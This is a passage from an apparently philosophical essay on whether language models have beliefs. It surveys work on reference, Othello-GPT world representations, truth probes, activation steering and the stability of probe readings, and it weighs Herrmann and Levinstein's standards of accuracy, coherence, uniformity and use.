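Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they argue it could form hypotheses about what kind of world would produce the messages it observes, as scientists do about things too small to see. They also note that many models now process images as well as text, so the objection doesn't apply to them in its original form.

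Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, answer the objection with externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's head. Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which says that he proved arithmetic incomplete. When Luke repeats this, he says something false, because Gödel proved it. But his claim is still about Peano, even though he couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, because he picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in sand, the name would refer to nobody. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *Making AI Intelligible*, similarly hold that "Paris" is about Paris because of the history of the name's use. The text that models learn from has that history too.

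Mandelkern and Linzen claim to show only that isolation from the world doesn't prevent a model's words from referring, not that the words do refer. Their argument is also about the words a model outputs, and a speaker can produce a meaningful sentence without believing it, as when someone recites French phonetically. In the Paris case, the researcher wrote the sentence, so its meaning isn't in doubt. To apply externalism to the activations, one would have to say that they inherit their reference from the text that shaped them. That could explain why a state is about Paris rather than some other city, but not why the state represents that Paris is in France rather than that people write that it is.

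Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that even referring to something by name requires an intention to use the name as others do, and that models can't have such an intention. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person isn't using the name to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention can be as implicit as a young child's, and leave open whether models have one.

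Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept implicit intentions. On their account, a speaker intends "bat" to mean the animal if a thought about the animal explains why they said it. If so, whether a model has such intentions depends on which internal states cause its output and what those states represent, which experiments can investigate. Part of their case against models relies on the training goal, so it depends on the step that Levinstein and Herrmann reject. They also argue that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it means an animal or a piece of sports equipment. This is true only of the vector that enters the first layer, because attention then adds information from earlier words.

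Another reply to Bender and Koller is that a state gets its meaning from its conceptual role, its place in a network of inferences. On this view, a state means "Paris is in France" partly because it leads the model to accept "Paris is in Europe" and reject "Paris is in Spain". This suits language models, since relations between words are what they learn. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which GPT-3, a text-only model, was given examples of reddish colours with their numerical codes and could then predict the codes of blues.

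Conceptual role alone doesn't determine reference, though. Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth, exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers isn't H₂O. Its inhabitants make the same inferences about "water" as we do, but their word refers to a different substance. If Twin Earth has its own Paris and a model trained on the same text, that model's states have the same roles as our model's but are about a different city. Harding reports that Ellie Pavlick, who defends conceptual role for language models, therefore adds a causal account of reference. The combination is more promising than either part alone, because the causal history would determine which city a state is about and the role would determine what the state represents about that city.

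### The Othello network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022) tested whether a model trained only to predict sequences of words can come to represent what the words are about. They used the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A game can be written as a list of squares, such as F5, D6, C3. The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

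Othello-GPT's top predicted move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. It couldn't simply have memorised games, because a version whose training data left out one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%. Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes on an untrained network.

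Even so, the network might have stored only the list of moves, and the probes, themselves small neural networks, might have computed the board from it. To rule this out, the researchers changed the activations until the probe reported a different state for one square, for example black instead of white. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both legal moves missed and illegal moves predicted. Without the change, they averaged 2.68 errors against the same altered board. The method also worked for positions that no legal game can reach, which the network can't have seen in training (0.06 errors against 2.59).

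Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network uses a simpler code, which records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent. A linear probe can read this with up to 99.6% accuracy. Adding a single vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer changed the predicted moves about as reliably as the earlier method. But late in the game, the network often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where it had worked out the complete board, so it must have other ways of finding them. Changing the board representation late in the game still changed the predicted moves, which suggests that the network uses several methods at once. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5,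 and concluded that all of them learn the board layout.

These results are strong evidence against premise 2, at least as a general claim about prediction. They bear less on the Paris example. A computer program generated the random games, so there was no physical board, and the list of moves determines each position. A sceptic can therefore describe the board representation as a useful summary of the text. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the rules of Othello to a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others. No such rules determine from the words alone whether "Paris is in France" is true. Goldstein and Levinstein also cite a study closer to the Paris example. In it, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark decoded the locations of real places from the activations of Llama 2 models, but decoding meets only the first of Harding's conditions.

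### Three theories of content

What a state is about also depends on the theory of content, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models do well on all the main ones. On informational theories, a state represents something by carrying information about it. The Othello probes show this, and a truth probe that works on new topics would be similar evidence for statements like "Paris is in France". But this condition is easy to meet. Activations that carry information about Paris's location also carry information about what people write about Paris, so an informational theory needs a further condition to determine which of the two the state represents.

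Causal theories require a suitable causal connection between a state and what it represents, and Jerry Fodor's version also requires the state to affect behaviour. Othello-GPT's activations meet Fodor's requirement, because changing them changes the moves it predicts. The connection to the world is harder to establish, because Paris affects a text-only model only through what people have written. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that causal chains can be long and don't have to run directly from the object to the state. A barometer reading represents a coming storm, for example, even though a drop in air pressure causes both. A model's state could therefore be about Paris, but it could also be about people's sentences about Paris, which are on the same causal chain and closer to the model.

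In teleological theories, a state's content depends on its function, which is whatever natural selection or a similar process favoured it for doing. Toads, for example, have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution favoured these states because they helped toads catch flies. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a similar process because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. Their argument is about training in general, but it fits Othello-GPT well. Tracking the board helps the network predict legal moves, so that is plausibly the state's function.

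On a teleological account, whether a state has the function of tracking truth depends on which phase of training shaped it. Pre-training favours whatever helps predict text, and when most people are wrong, tracking what they say will usually predict their writing better than tracking the facts. Later training that rewards correct answers could give the same state the function of tracking facts. Harding reports that Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière suggest something similar, that such training gives models tasks that involve the world. Testing a state on "Paris is in France" can't show which function it has, because the sentence is both true and what people write.

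## What role a truth representation must play to count as a belief

A model's internal state can represent "Paris is in France" as true while being part of a supposition or a story. On views that look for beliefs inside the model, whether the state is a belief or a supposition depends mostly on its role in the model. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for a truth representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each standard to different degrees, and the better it meets them overall, the more sense it makes to treat it as a belief.

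The standards are meant to pick out representations that function as beliefs inside the model and that researchers can find and learn from. A model might have a state that does everything a belief does but that nobody can locate. Herrmann and Levinstein wouldn't count that state as a belief, so their standards are partly about the needs of researchers. If no model meets the standards, they think it would not be very useful to say that models have beliefs.

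### Accuracy

Accuracy requires that what researchers decode mostly matches the facts on topics where the model ought to have true beliefs. If the model has yes-or-no beliefs, many of them should be true. If it has credences, researchers can use the Brier score, the average squared difference between each credence and the truth (1 for a true statement, 0 for a false one), where lower is better. Suppose 70% of the statements in a set are true. A probe that gives all of them 0.99 scores 0.29, and a probe that gives all of them 0.7 scores 0.21. The Brier score therefore penalises unwarranted confidence, which counting correct answers would not do.

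The standard exists because beliefs are supposed to explain success. A model may answer geography questions well because its beliefs about geography are accurate and it relies on them. If its supposed beliefs were mostly false and this made no difference to its answers, something else would have to explain its success.

Herrmann and Levinstein also draw on Davidson's principle of charity. Someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language has to assume that the speaker is right about most obvious things, such as whether it is raining or there are chairs in the room, though the speaker can still be wrong about less obvious matters such as monetary policy. Without this assumption, the interpreter could never connect the speaker's words to anything.

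To count as a belief, a truth representation must work across different kinds of statements. Probes trained on number comparisons met this requirement when they also sorted true Spanish translations from false ones, but other probes failed it, doing worse than chance once researchers added "not" to the statements. Even a probe that meets the requirement may be tracking what is widely accepted rather than what is true. Researchers can't use disputed questions to tell which, because there are no agreed answers to score the probe against.

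Some researchers therefore do not test for accuracy. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measures models' views on subjective questions, which have no agreed answers, so it relies on coherence and consistency instead. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to validate a method on settled questions before extending it to others. Without that first step, it is hard to know whether a consistent answer reflects a belief or a habit of phrasing.

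Taken literally, the accuracy standard seems to deny beliefs to a model trained on falsehoods. Suppose developers trained a model only on text from an invented world where Paris is in Peru and whales are fish. The model might mark these claims as true, draw conclusions from them and rely on them in all its answers. A person raised on false teachings would do the same, and hardly anyone would say that this person had no beliefs. (A few false facts implanted in an ordinary model pose no such problem, since the standard doesn't require accuracy on every topic.)

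Herrmann and Levinstein consider a different standard, reasonableness, under which decoded beliefs should fit the model's evidence. They reject it for models trained on huge amounts of ordinary text because reasonableness is much harder to test than truth, and because true beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, lead to success. But they allow in a footnote that it may suit models trained on specially prepared text.

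That concession suggests that accuracy is a test of whether researchers have found a belief, and not part of what a belief is. Their own argument also supports this, because they don't use the word for states that are both inaccurate and irrelevant to performance, and the Peru model's states would affect its performance a great deal. But switching to reasonableness creates a problem. A state that tracks what people write fits the training text at least as well as a state that tracks the facts, so the new standard couldn't help researchers tell the two apart.

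### Coherence

Coherence requires a model's yes-or-no beliefs to be close to logically consistent and its credences to roughly obey the laws of probability. A method that gives readings for two statements should also give one for their combination, and it should give the same reading for "The cup is to the right of the dog" as for "The dog is to the left of the cup".

Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to "Paris is in France" and 0.6 to "Paris is not in France". Exactly one of these is true, so the credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.5. A person with these credences would pay 90 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if Paris is in France, and 60 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it isn't. They would spend $1.50 and get back $1 either way.

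A model can't collect on bets, but incoherent credences have another defect that doesn't depend on money. Compare the pair above with 0.65 and 0.35, which add up to 1:

| Credences | Squared error if Paris is in France | Squared error if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.01 + 0.36 = 0.37 | 0.81 + 0.16 = 0.97 |
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.1225 + 0.1225 = 0.245 | 0.4225 + 0.4225 = 0.845 |

The coherent pair is closer to the truth in both cases. Every incoherent pair has a coherent alternative with this advantage, so someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to be coherent. Coherence also limits credences in combined propositions. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in "Paris is in France" and 0.8 in "Proust was a French author" must have a credence between 0.7 and 0.8 that both are true to be coherent.

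Herrmann and Levinstein also have practical reasons for the coherence standard. If rewording a sentence changes the reading, there is no good answer to what the model believes. Researchers can also test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a coherent model's credence that it is even and its credence that it is odd should add up to 1.

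For the same reason, coherence alone can't identify beliefs. A probe that detected what is commonly believed would pass a coherence test, and so would one that detected what is true in a consistent novel.

Beliefs should also respond to each other. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe's truth readings respond to each other in this way. They gave models a premise, such as "December is during the winter for New York", stated that it was correct or incorrect, and then gave a hypothesis, such as "In New York, days are shortest in December". A supporting premise should raise the probe's reading for the hypothesis, a contradicting one should lower it, and an irrelevant one should leave it unchanged. They tested Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and OLMo (7 billion), both with and without training to follow instructions.

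Relevant premises shifted probe scores in the right direction. On school science questions, one probe on the smaller Llama 2 gave hypotheses an average score of 0.50 with no premise. After an affirmed premise, the average rose to 0.78 for hypotheses that followed from it and fell to 0.24 for those that contradicted it. The researchers had trained this probe without premises, so it hadn't simply learned to use them.

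But irrelevant premises also moved the reading. When the researchers replaced each word of the premise with random characters, the reading moved 1.04 times as much, on average, as it did for the real premise. Unrelated sentences moved it 0.90 times as much. Some of these sentences came from a list of possibly relevant facts, so a small effect might be legitimate for them, but not for random characters. Training the probes with premises present lowered these ratios to between about 0.4 and 0.7. The larger Llama 2 was not consistently better.

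Another result is even harder to reconcile with belief. In a second dataset, the statements described pictures that the model couldn't see, such as the premise "Four children are playing in some water" and the hypothesis "The children are wet". For hypotheses that followed from their premise, one probe's average score rose from 0.50 to 0.67 when the text called the premise correct, and to 0.75 when the text called it incorrect. The score should have fallen in the second case if the model accepted what the text said about the premise, and should have been the same in both cases if the model ignored this and assessed the premise independently. Schouten and colleagues suspect that the probe picked up patterns in how people write such captions.

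Schouten and colleagues conclude that the models showed only limited coherence, and that describing the readings of current truth probes as beliefs misrepresents the models. But the limited coherence could be due to the probes. They tried several training methods to reduce this risk, but all of the resulting probes were linear and read the same place in the text.

They also found no layer where a probe did better than chance while ignoring the premises. This bears on the difference between believing and supposing. Someone who supposes for the sake of argument that New York is in Australia can work out when its days are shortest while still believing that it is in the United States. To do the same, a model would need to represent a claim as true or false separately from whether it follows from the text, and there was no sign of this in the probe results.

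### Uniformity

Uniformity requires a model to represent truth the same way across subjects, so that researchers can decode it the same way. If one direction in a model's activations separates truths from falsehoods about cities, it should also do so for the sizes of numbers and the properties of job applicants. If truths about plants lay at the opposite end of that direction, Herrmann and Levinstein would count that as a different code.

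If a model represents truth uniformly across subjects, researchers could decode its beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answers. Decoding has transferred successfully from number comparisons to Spanish translations. But Marks and Tegmark found that the truth direction could differ even between statements about cities and the negations of those statements, which Herrmann and Levinstein treat as weak evidence against uniformity.

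Many directions unrelated to truth are uniform across subjects. For example, a probe that detects the word "not" would work on every subject, because the word looks much the same in sentences about cities as in sentences about plants.

Uniformity is probably not a condition for belief. Herrmann and Levinstein call it a pragmatic requirement and say that what counts as uniform depends on the available techniques. Marks and Tegmark found that probes for combined statements work better in later layers, perhaps because the model evaluates A and B before it evaluates "A and B". A researcher who always used the same layer would therefore decode some sentences better than others. Someone with a theory of which layer to use for each sentence could decode them all, and the representation would then be highly uniform by Herrmann and Levinstein's standard. The model would be the same in both cases,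 so uniformity in this sense can't determine whether it has beliefs. We also accept that a person has beliefs about both plants and cities without checking whether their brain encodes the two kinds of fact in the same format.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept part of this. They say a model that tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but not a single belief-like representation.

A related question, which does concern the model, is whether its later layers can use the different codes together. To evaluate "Paris is in France and roses are plants", the model has to combine a verdict about cities with a verdict about plants. If it does this reliably, the two verdicts work as parts of one system, even if no single direction captures both. If it can't, its verdicts are isolated from each other in a way that beliefs usually aren't. But this is better described as a test of coherence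 and use.

### Use

The fourth standard requires the model to use the representation as one would use a belief when it works out what to write. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, someone about to go out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the truth direction. If the model now recommends the newspaper, which would give at least some protection, it was probably relying on the altered representation. If the advice stays the same, it probably wasn't. If the reply turns into nonsense, the researchers may just have damaged the model.

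This standard comes closest to the ordinary idea that beliefs guide action, but it is also the hardest to test. A belief's effect on behaviour depends on other factors, such as the model's aim. True beliefs help a model whether it aims to inform people or to deceive them, but it would write opposite things in the two cases. Researchers who don't know the aim can't say how the model's output should change when its belief changes.

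Marks and Tegmark avoided the problem by giving the model a task with an obvious aim. They asked the model whether a statement was true or false, shifted its activations along the candidate truth direction, and measured how the probabilities of the words "True" and "False" changed. Of the directions they compared, the difference-of-means direction was the most effective at making the model call false statements true. This shows only that the direction affects how the model labels statements. A state that merely controlled the choice between the words "True" and "False" would produce the same result.

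*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) examines wrong answers that models can recognise as wrong when asked a checking question, and finds that the models seldom take them back. Shifting the internal state that marks an answer as correct or incorrect changes whether the model takes it back. Taking back an answer is a more belief-like effect than picking a label, although it still concerns the truth of a statement the model has just made.

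Schouten and colleagues tested the role of the truth direction in inference. In the larger Llama 2, they shifted the activations for an affirmed premise towards "false" in layers 8 to 14, without changing the text, and then read the hypothesis along the same direction. The readings fell for hypotheses that followed from the premise and rose for those that contradicted it. Whether the model represents one sentence as true therefore partly determines whether it represents another as true, as one would expect if these representations were beliefs. But the largest average change was only about ten percentage points, which means that much of the inference must either rely on other representations or survive the intervention.

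*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines competing beliefs in Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers asked the models questions such as "What is the capital of France?", often after a false statement that it was New York, and let them reason in writing before answering. They define a belief as a representation of a concept, such as Paris or New York, that arises in response to the text. To measure a belief's strength, they took the activations from each step of the reasoning and inserted them into a separate run of the model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted Paris as present at that step.

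The measure they report is the difference between the proportions for the two answers. It is positive when the correct answer dominates and negative when the false one does. These are the medians for 300 questions per model:

| Text before the question | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer, mentioned in passing | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
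| The same, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The same, credited to an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The same, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The same, with an instruction to treat the user as the authority | −0.49 | 0.12 |

Stating the false answer had a much greater effect than mentioning it, so the measure isn't just a count of words in the prompt. The source also mattered, as it should for a belief, though only slightly in Llama.

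To test whether the dominant concept affects the answer, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took activations that encoded the losing answer and added them back at every tenth step of the reasoning. They counted a success if the relative scores of the two answers moved in the intended direction, even if the model's answer stayed the same. On the factual questions, pushing towards the false answer succeeded in 85.4% of cases for Gemma and 75.5% for Llama, and pushing towards the correct answer succeeded in 66.7% and 83.3%. On a second task, which asked what a pronoun referred to, the success rates were between 67.3% and 82.6%. If the intervention did nothing, these figures should be about 50%.

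This is good evidence that the measured states influence what the models write, but weaker evidence that they are beliefs. "New York" is a concept, and a model can represent it because it is about to reject the claim that New York is the capital. Adding a New York vector may also make the words "New York" more likely for the same reason that talking about New York does. In the last two rows of the table, an instruction to defer to the user shifted the measure further towards the false answer than crediting the claim to an encyclopedia did. Yet the instruction gives no evidence about France, and a person who followed it would say "New York" while still believing that the capital is Paris. This suggests that the measure partly tracks the answer the model is going to give.

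Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define beliefs by how they guide behaviour because they want to separate what a model represents as true from what is true. That aim is fair, since false beliefs also guide behaviour. But guiding behaviour is not enough to make a state a belief, because intentions and suppositions do it too. Herrmann and Levinstein combine use with the other three standards to exclude such states.

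The same experiments also tested whether a model can report the strength of these states, which none of the four standards requires. The models saw 30 questions labelled 1, 2 or 3 according to the measured strength of one answer, with no explanation of the labels, and then had to label new questions. On factual questions, Gemma was right 42% to 48% of the time and Llama 46% to 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. On the pronoun task, Llama was barely above chance. When the researchers inserted the false answer's vector on factual questions, Gemma gave that answer the top label 47% of the time, up from 17%, although the text was the same. The labels therefore depended partly on the internal state, but the models' access to it was patchy.

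### How well models meet all four standards

These studies each test one or two of the standards. Mendozza and Søgaard applied all four to the same models, using linear probes on the residual stream and on single attention heads. The residual stream, which most truth probes use, is the running vector for each token to which every layer adds its results. Attention heads are the parallel parts of each layer's attention mechanism.

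Large models did well on accuracy. Shifting activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did, which is evidence that the models use these representations. Coherence was only moderate across models. Probes trained on varied data found truth directions that were consistent across domains, so the models also met the uniformity standard, at least when the probes had the right training data. The results were especially encouraging for single heads.

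The coherence result agrees with what Schouten and colleagues found in much smaller models. Given both studies, coherence is the one of the four criteria that we can be least confident models meet. It arguably also matters most for belief, because a state that changes when someone adds random characters is not much like a settled view about New York.

The good result for uniformity shows that researchers can use one direction across domains, but it doesn't show that the model does. Like the general probe that Ying and colleagues trained, a direction found by training on many domains may combine several narrow ones.

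The evidence for use is also less uniform than "reliably" suggests, because different studies shift different things. Schouten and colleagues found that a shift along a truth direction modestly changed other truth readings in a 13-billion-parameter model. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found that a shift towards a concept changed the balance between two answers in models with 27 and 70 billion parameters. Only the first result directly concerns a state that marks a statement as true.

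### Whether beliefs must be stable

People expect beliefs to last. Someone who believed on Monday that Paris is in France should still believe it on Tuesday unless they have learned something in between. The usual formal account of how credences should change is conditionalization. If P₀ is a person's credences before learning E, and P₁ is their credences afterwards, then for any hypothesis H,

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E)

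When a person learns E, their new credence in H should equal their old credence in H given E. This limits how fast a reasonable person can change their mind. To go from 0.1 to 0.9, they have to learn something 81 times as probable if H is true as if H is false.

Herrmann and Levinstein set no standard for how a model's beliefs should change over time. One reason is that philosophers disagree more about how beliefs should change than about how they should fit together at one time. Some hold that people should plan to conditionalize on new evidence but are not irrational if they later fail to. Another reason is that probe research had hardly begun to compare a model's states at different times. It is also unclear which changes a standard should cover. There is no obvious reason for a model's beliefs to be stable during training, but Herrmann and Levinstein think it may be reasonable to expect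 some stability within one conversation.

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, using yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" The probe read the model's activations at the answer, "Yes" or "No", and separated correct answers from incorrect ones. The researchers then put a short exchange before the questions, in which the user declared it "opposite day" and the model began giving reversed answers. After a few turns, the probe scored wrong answers to new questions as more factual than right ones.

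That probe may have been tracking which answer the conversation required. To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe on ordinary and opposite-day questions together, so that one direction had to work for both. They then tested it over longer conversations, including one about whether the model was conscious and one in which the model praised the power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The probe's readings stayed fairly steady for basic science questions but reversed for questions on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious experiences).

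These conversations were scripts from elsewhere that the researchers replayed to the model, though a conversation the model took part in had a similar effect. A science-fiction story presented as a story changed the readings much less. When the script was an argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth.

If these readings were credences, the reversals would be hard to defend, because a few pages of dialogue in which a chatbot says that it is a god are nowhere near 81 times as probable if it is one as if it is not. The readings could instead reflect what the model treats as established in the conversation. In that case they are closer to suppositions, and the second probe has a subtler form of the first one's fault. Either way, accuracy at the start of a conversation doesn't guarantee accuracy later. Lampinen and colleagues also found that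 shifting activations along the same direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation, so a model can meet the use standard at one point and not at another.

Answering consistently doesn't guarantee stability either. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that models could give the same correct answer every time, then stop giving it under even mild interference from the surrounding text.

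Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a modest requirement that new information should not generally cause a model to drop certain beliefs. In Lampinen and colleagues' conversations, Gemma's readings on basic science would roughly meet this requirement, but its readings on the topic of the conversation would not.

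## Whether the belief is the model's own

A truth representation could be accurate and coherent, and affect what a language model writes, without being the model's own belief. It could instead be part of a supposition or a record of what somebody else thinks. A detective can work out what would follow if the butler were guilty without believing that he is, and a biographer can reason from a general's view of the enemy's position while knowing that the view was wrong. Language models write detective stories and biographies, so they may represent propositions in these ways too.

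### Falsehood as a defect

According to *Are language models rational?*, belief differs from similar attitudes in that it is defective whenever it is false. A person who wrongly believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, even if the belief gives them useful confidence in the kitchen. They would make no mistake by only imagining it.

The paper argues that pre-training alone doesn't make any of a model's representations beliefs:

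1. What a state in a model is supposed to do depends on what training optimised the model for.
2. Pre-training optimises a model only for matching the probabilities of tokens in its training text.
3. A false representation can help with this as much as a true one, for example if a simplified and inaccurate picture of the world predicts the text more efficiently.
4. So a representation in such a model isn't defective merely because it is false, which means that it isn't a belief.

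This argument would apply even to a model with a complete and accurate picture of the world, because a false picture that predicted the same text would work equally well.

But the purpose of the whole model doesn't settle the purpose of its parts. Natural selection favoured hearts because they helped animals survive, yet a heart that can't pump blood is defective even if a machine keeps the animal alive. Likewise, pre-training could make truth the standard for a particular state. It would do so only if, as teleological theories of content also require, the state improved prediction by marking what is true rather than what people usually write.

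*Are language models rational?* limits its conclusion to models with pre-training alone and suggests three other ways to make truth the standard. Developers can use people's ratings to reward truthful answers, connect the model to a camera so that its states respond to what is in front of it, or pre-train it on text they have selected for being true. The selection has to be deliberate, because text that merely happens to be true wouldn't give the model's states the function of being true. So if two developers trained identical models on identical text, which one chose for its truth and the other for its low price, only the first developer's model would be a candidate for having beliefs, even though no probe could distinguish the two models.

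The paper also raises doubts about its own suggestions. People reward answers they believe to be true, which may still be false, and a camera records how things look, which can be misleading. The paper points out that similar doubts arise about human perception.

Whether a model ought to be coherent depends on the same standard. Humans have a reason to avoid contradictions because they learn from a world that contains none, but a model in pre-training learns from text that is full of them. If the paper is right, inconsistency is a fault only in models whose training has made truth a goal.

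### The beliefs of authors

Pre-training might instead favour states that track what the writer of a text believes. Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that models infer the beliefs and aims of a text's likely author, and that these inferences shape how they continue the text. In one example, Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the text described Pat as a physicist, a version of GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When the text said Pat had never seen the demonstration before, the model wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was incorrect.

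To show how training could produce such inferences, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. Type A authors believe one set of propositions, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both sets, including any contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions its author believes, without stating the author's type. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles and had it generate new ones. Of the new articles, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with type B and the remaining 36% only with type O. A linear probe could identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the network in the average state for type A articles, it generated type A propositions 89% of the time.

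This network has no consistent view of its own, although it can write a consistent article. Andreas concludes that when a model learns from people who disagree, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe anything, and that beliefs exist only for the individual authors it models.

This conclusion is easier to reach for the toy world than for real text. Nothing in the encyclopedia determines whether the A authors or the B authors are right, so representing the truth separately would not help the network. Real authors agree about most things, such as which country Paris is in. A model could be more efficient by representing the shared facts once and recording only where each author departs from them, and those shared facts would be something like a default view. GPT-3's correction of Pat is consistent with this, though a narrator who knows physics would have written the same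 correction.

### Alice's opinions and the probe

If a model represents other people's beliefs, a probe might find those instead of the model's own. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, investigated this for CCS, the method that trains a probe without labels by using the consistency between "Yes" and "No" answers. They first proved that many probes with no connection to knowledge satisfy its requirements perfectly. Let h be any yes-no feature of a question, such as whether it mentions bananas, with a value of 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" version of each question p⁺ = h and the "No" version p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

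consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear formula can express it, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They had Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, process film reviews, each followed by a claim that it was positive or negative. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each text, the unsupervised probes were right about the reviews only 50% of the time. Many of the CCS probes had learned to detect the added word perfectly.

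In the next experiment, the text included the opinion of Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies. The probes now predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes could have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the text, which would not require the model to represent Alice's beliefs.

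That explanation doesn't work for a third experiment, in which the text never stated Alice's opinion about the case. The model saw examples of Alice identifying the topics of short texts. She was always right unless the topic was a company, when she gave a wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. Farquhar and colleagues then trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting points. On new texts about companies, almost half the probes predicted the wrong answer that Alice would give, though they did well on other topics. But Alice's answers in the examples were wrong whenever the topic was a company, so the probes may simply have detected which answer fit that pattern, as in Jayabahu's task with allies and rivals.

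Other unsupervised methods mostly kept identifying the correct topic, and Farquhar and colleagues report that probes trained with labels worked well in all their experiments, so the activations still carried information about the right answers. Without labels, it is hard to determine which of several consistent signals to treat as the model's own view. Stricter consistency tests may not help, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as anyone's. Farquhar and colleagues also expect models to have many such signals, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps predict internet text.

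### Anna's belief and the colour of the cup

A later study, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), found parts of a model's computation that keep a character's view separate from the facts of a story. The models read short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." and then completed either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is". After a few examples, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B gave the right colour in 90% to 100% of cases.

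Steele and colleagues looked for small sets of directions in the activations that controlled these answers. They copied the activations along those directions from one text into the model's processing of another and checked whether the answer changed. One set, which they call a slot, held the colour. A slot they found using questions about Anna's belief also worked on questions about reality, and vice versa, with 87% to 95% of the effect. So the slot holds "blue" or "red" without determining whether that is what Anna believes or what is true.

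At the end of the question, the researchers found two more sets of directions, which they call routers, that determine which colour the model gives. To test the belief router, they copied it from a text about what someone believed about a different object in a different colour. In every case, the model switched from the cup's real colour to the one Anna believed it had. It didn't name the colour from the other text, as it would have if the router had carried that colour with it. The reality router had the opposite effect, and using the wrong router produced at most 16% of the switch in the main tests. Removing the belief router from OLMo cut its accuracy on questions about belief from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router cut its accuracy on questions about reality from 100% to 2%.

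In one version of Qwen, a linear probe on the colour word also identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the clause about belief or the one about reality. But changing the slot at that word affected answers about both belief and reality. A researcher who relied on the probe alone might have concluded that the model separated belief from reality in that slot.

These texts were short and followed a few templates, mostly about colours. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of the states they found are beliefs. "Reality" here means only what the narrator states, such as that the cup is red, so the experiment separates a character's view from the narrator's and leaves open whether the model has a view of its own. A harder test would use a narrator who contradicts what the model has learned, for example by saying that Anna believes Paris is in France but that in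 reality it is in Peru.

### What training on answers can't guarantee

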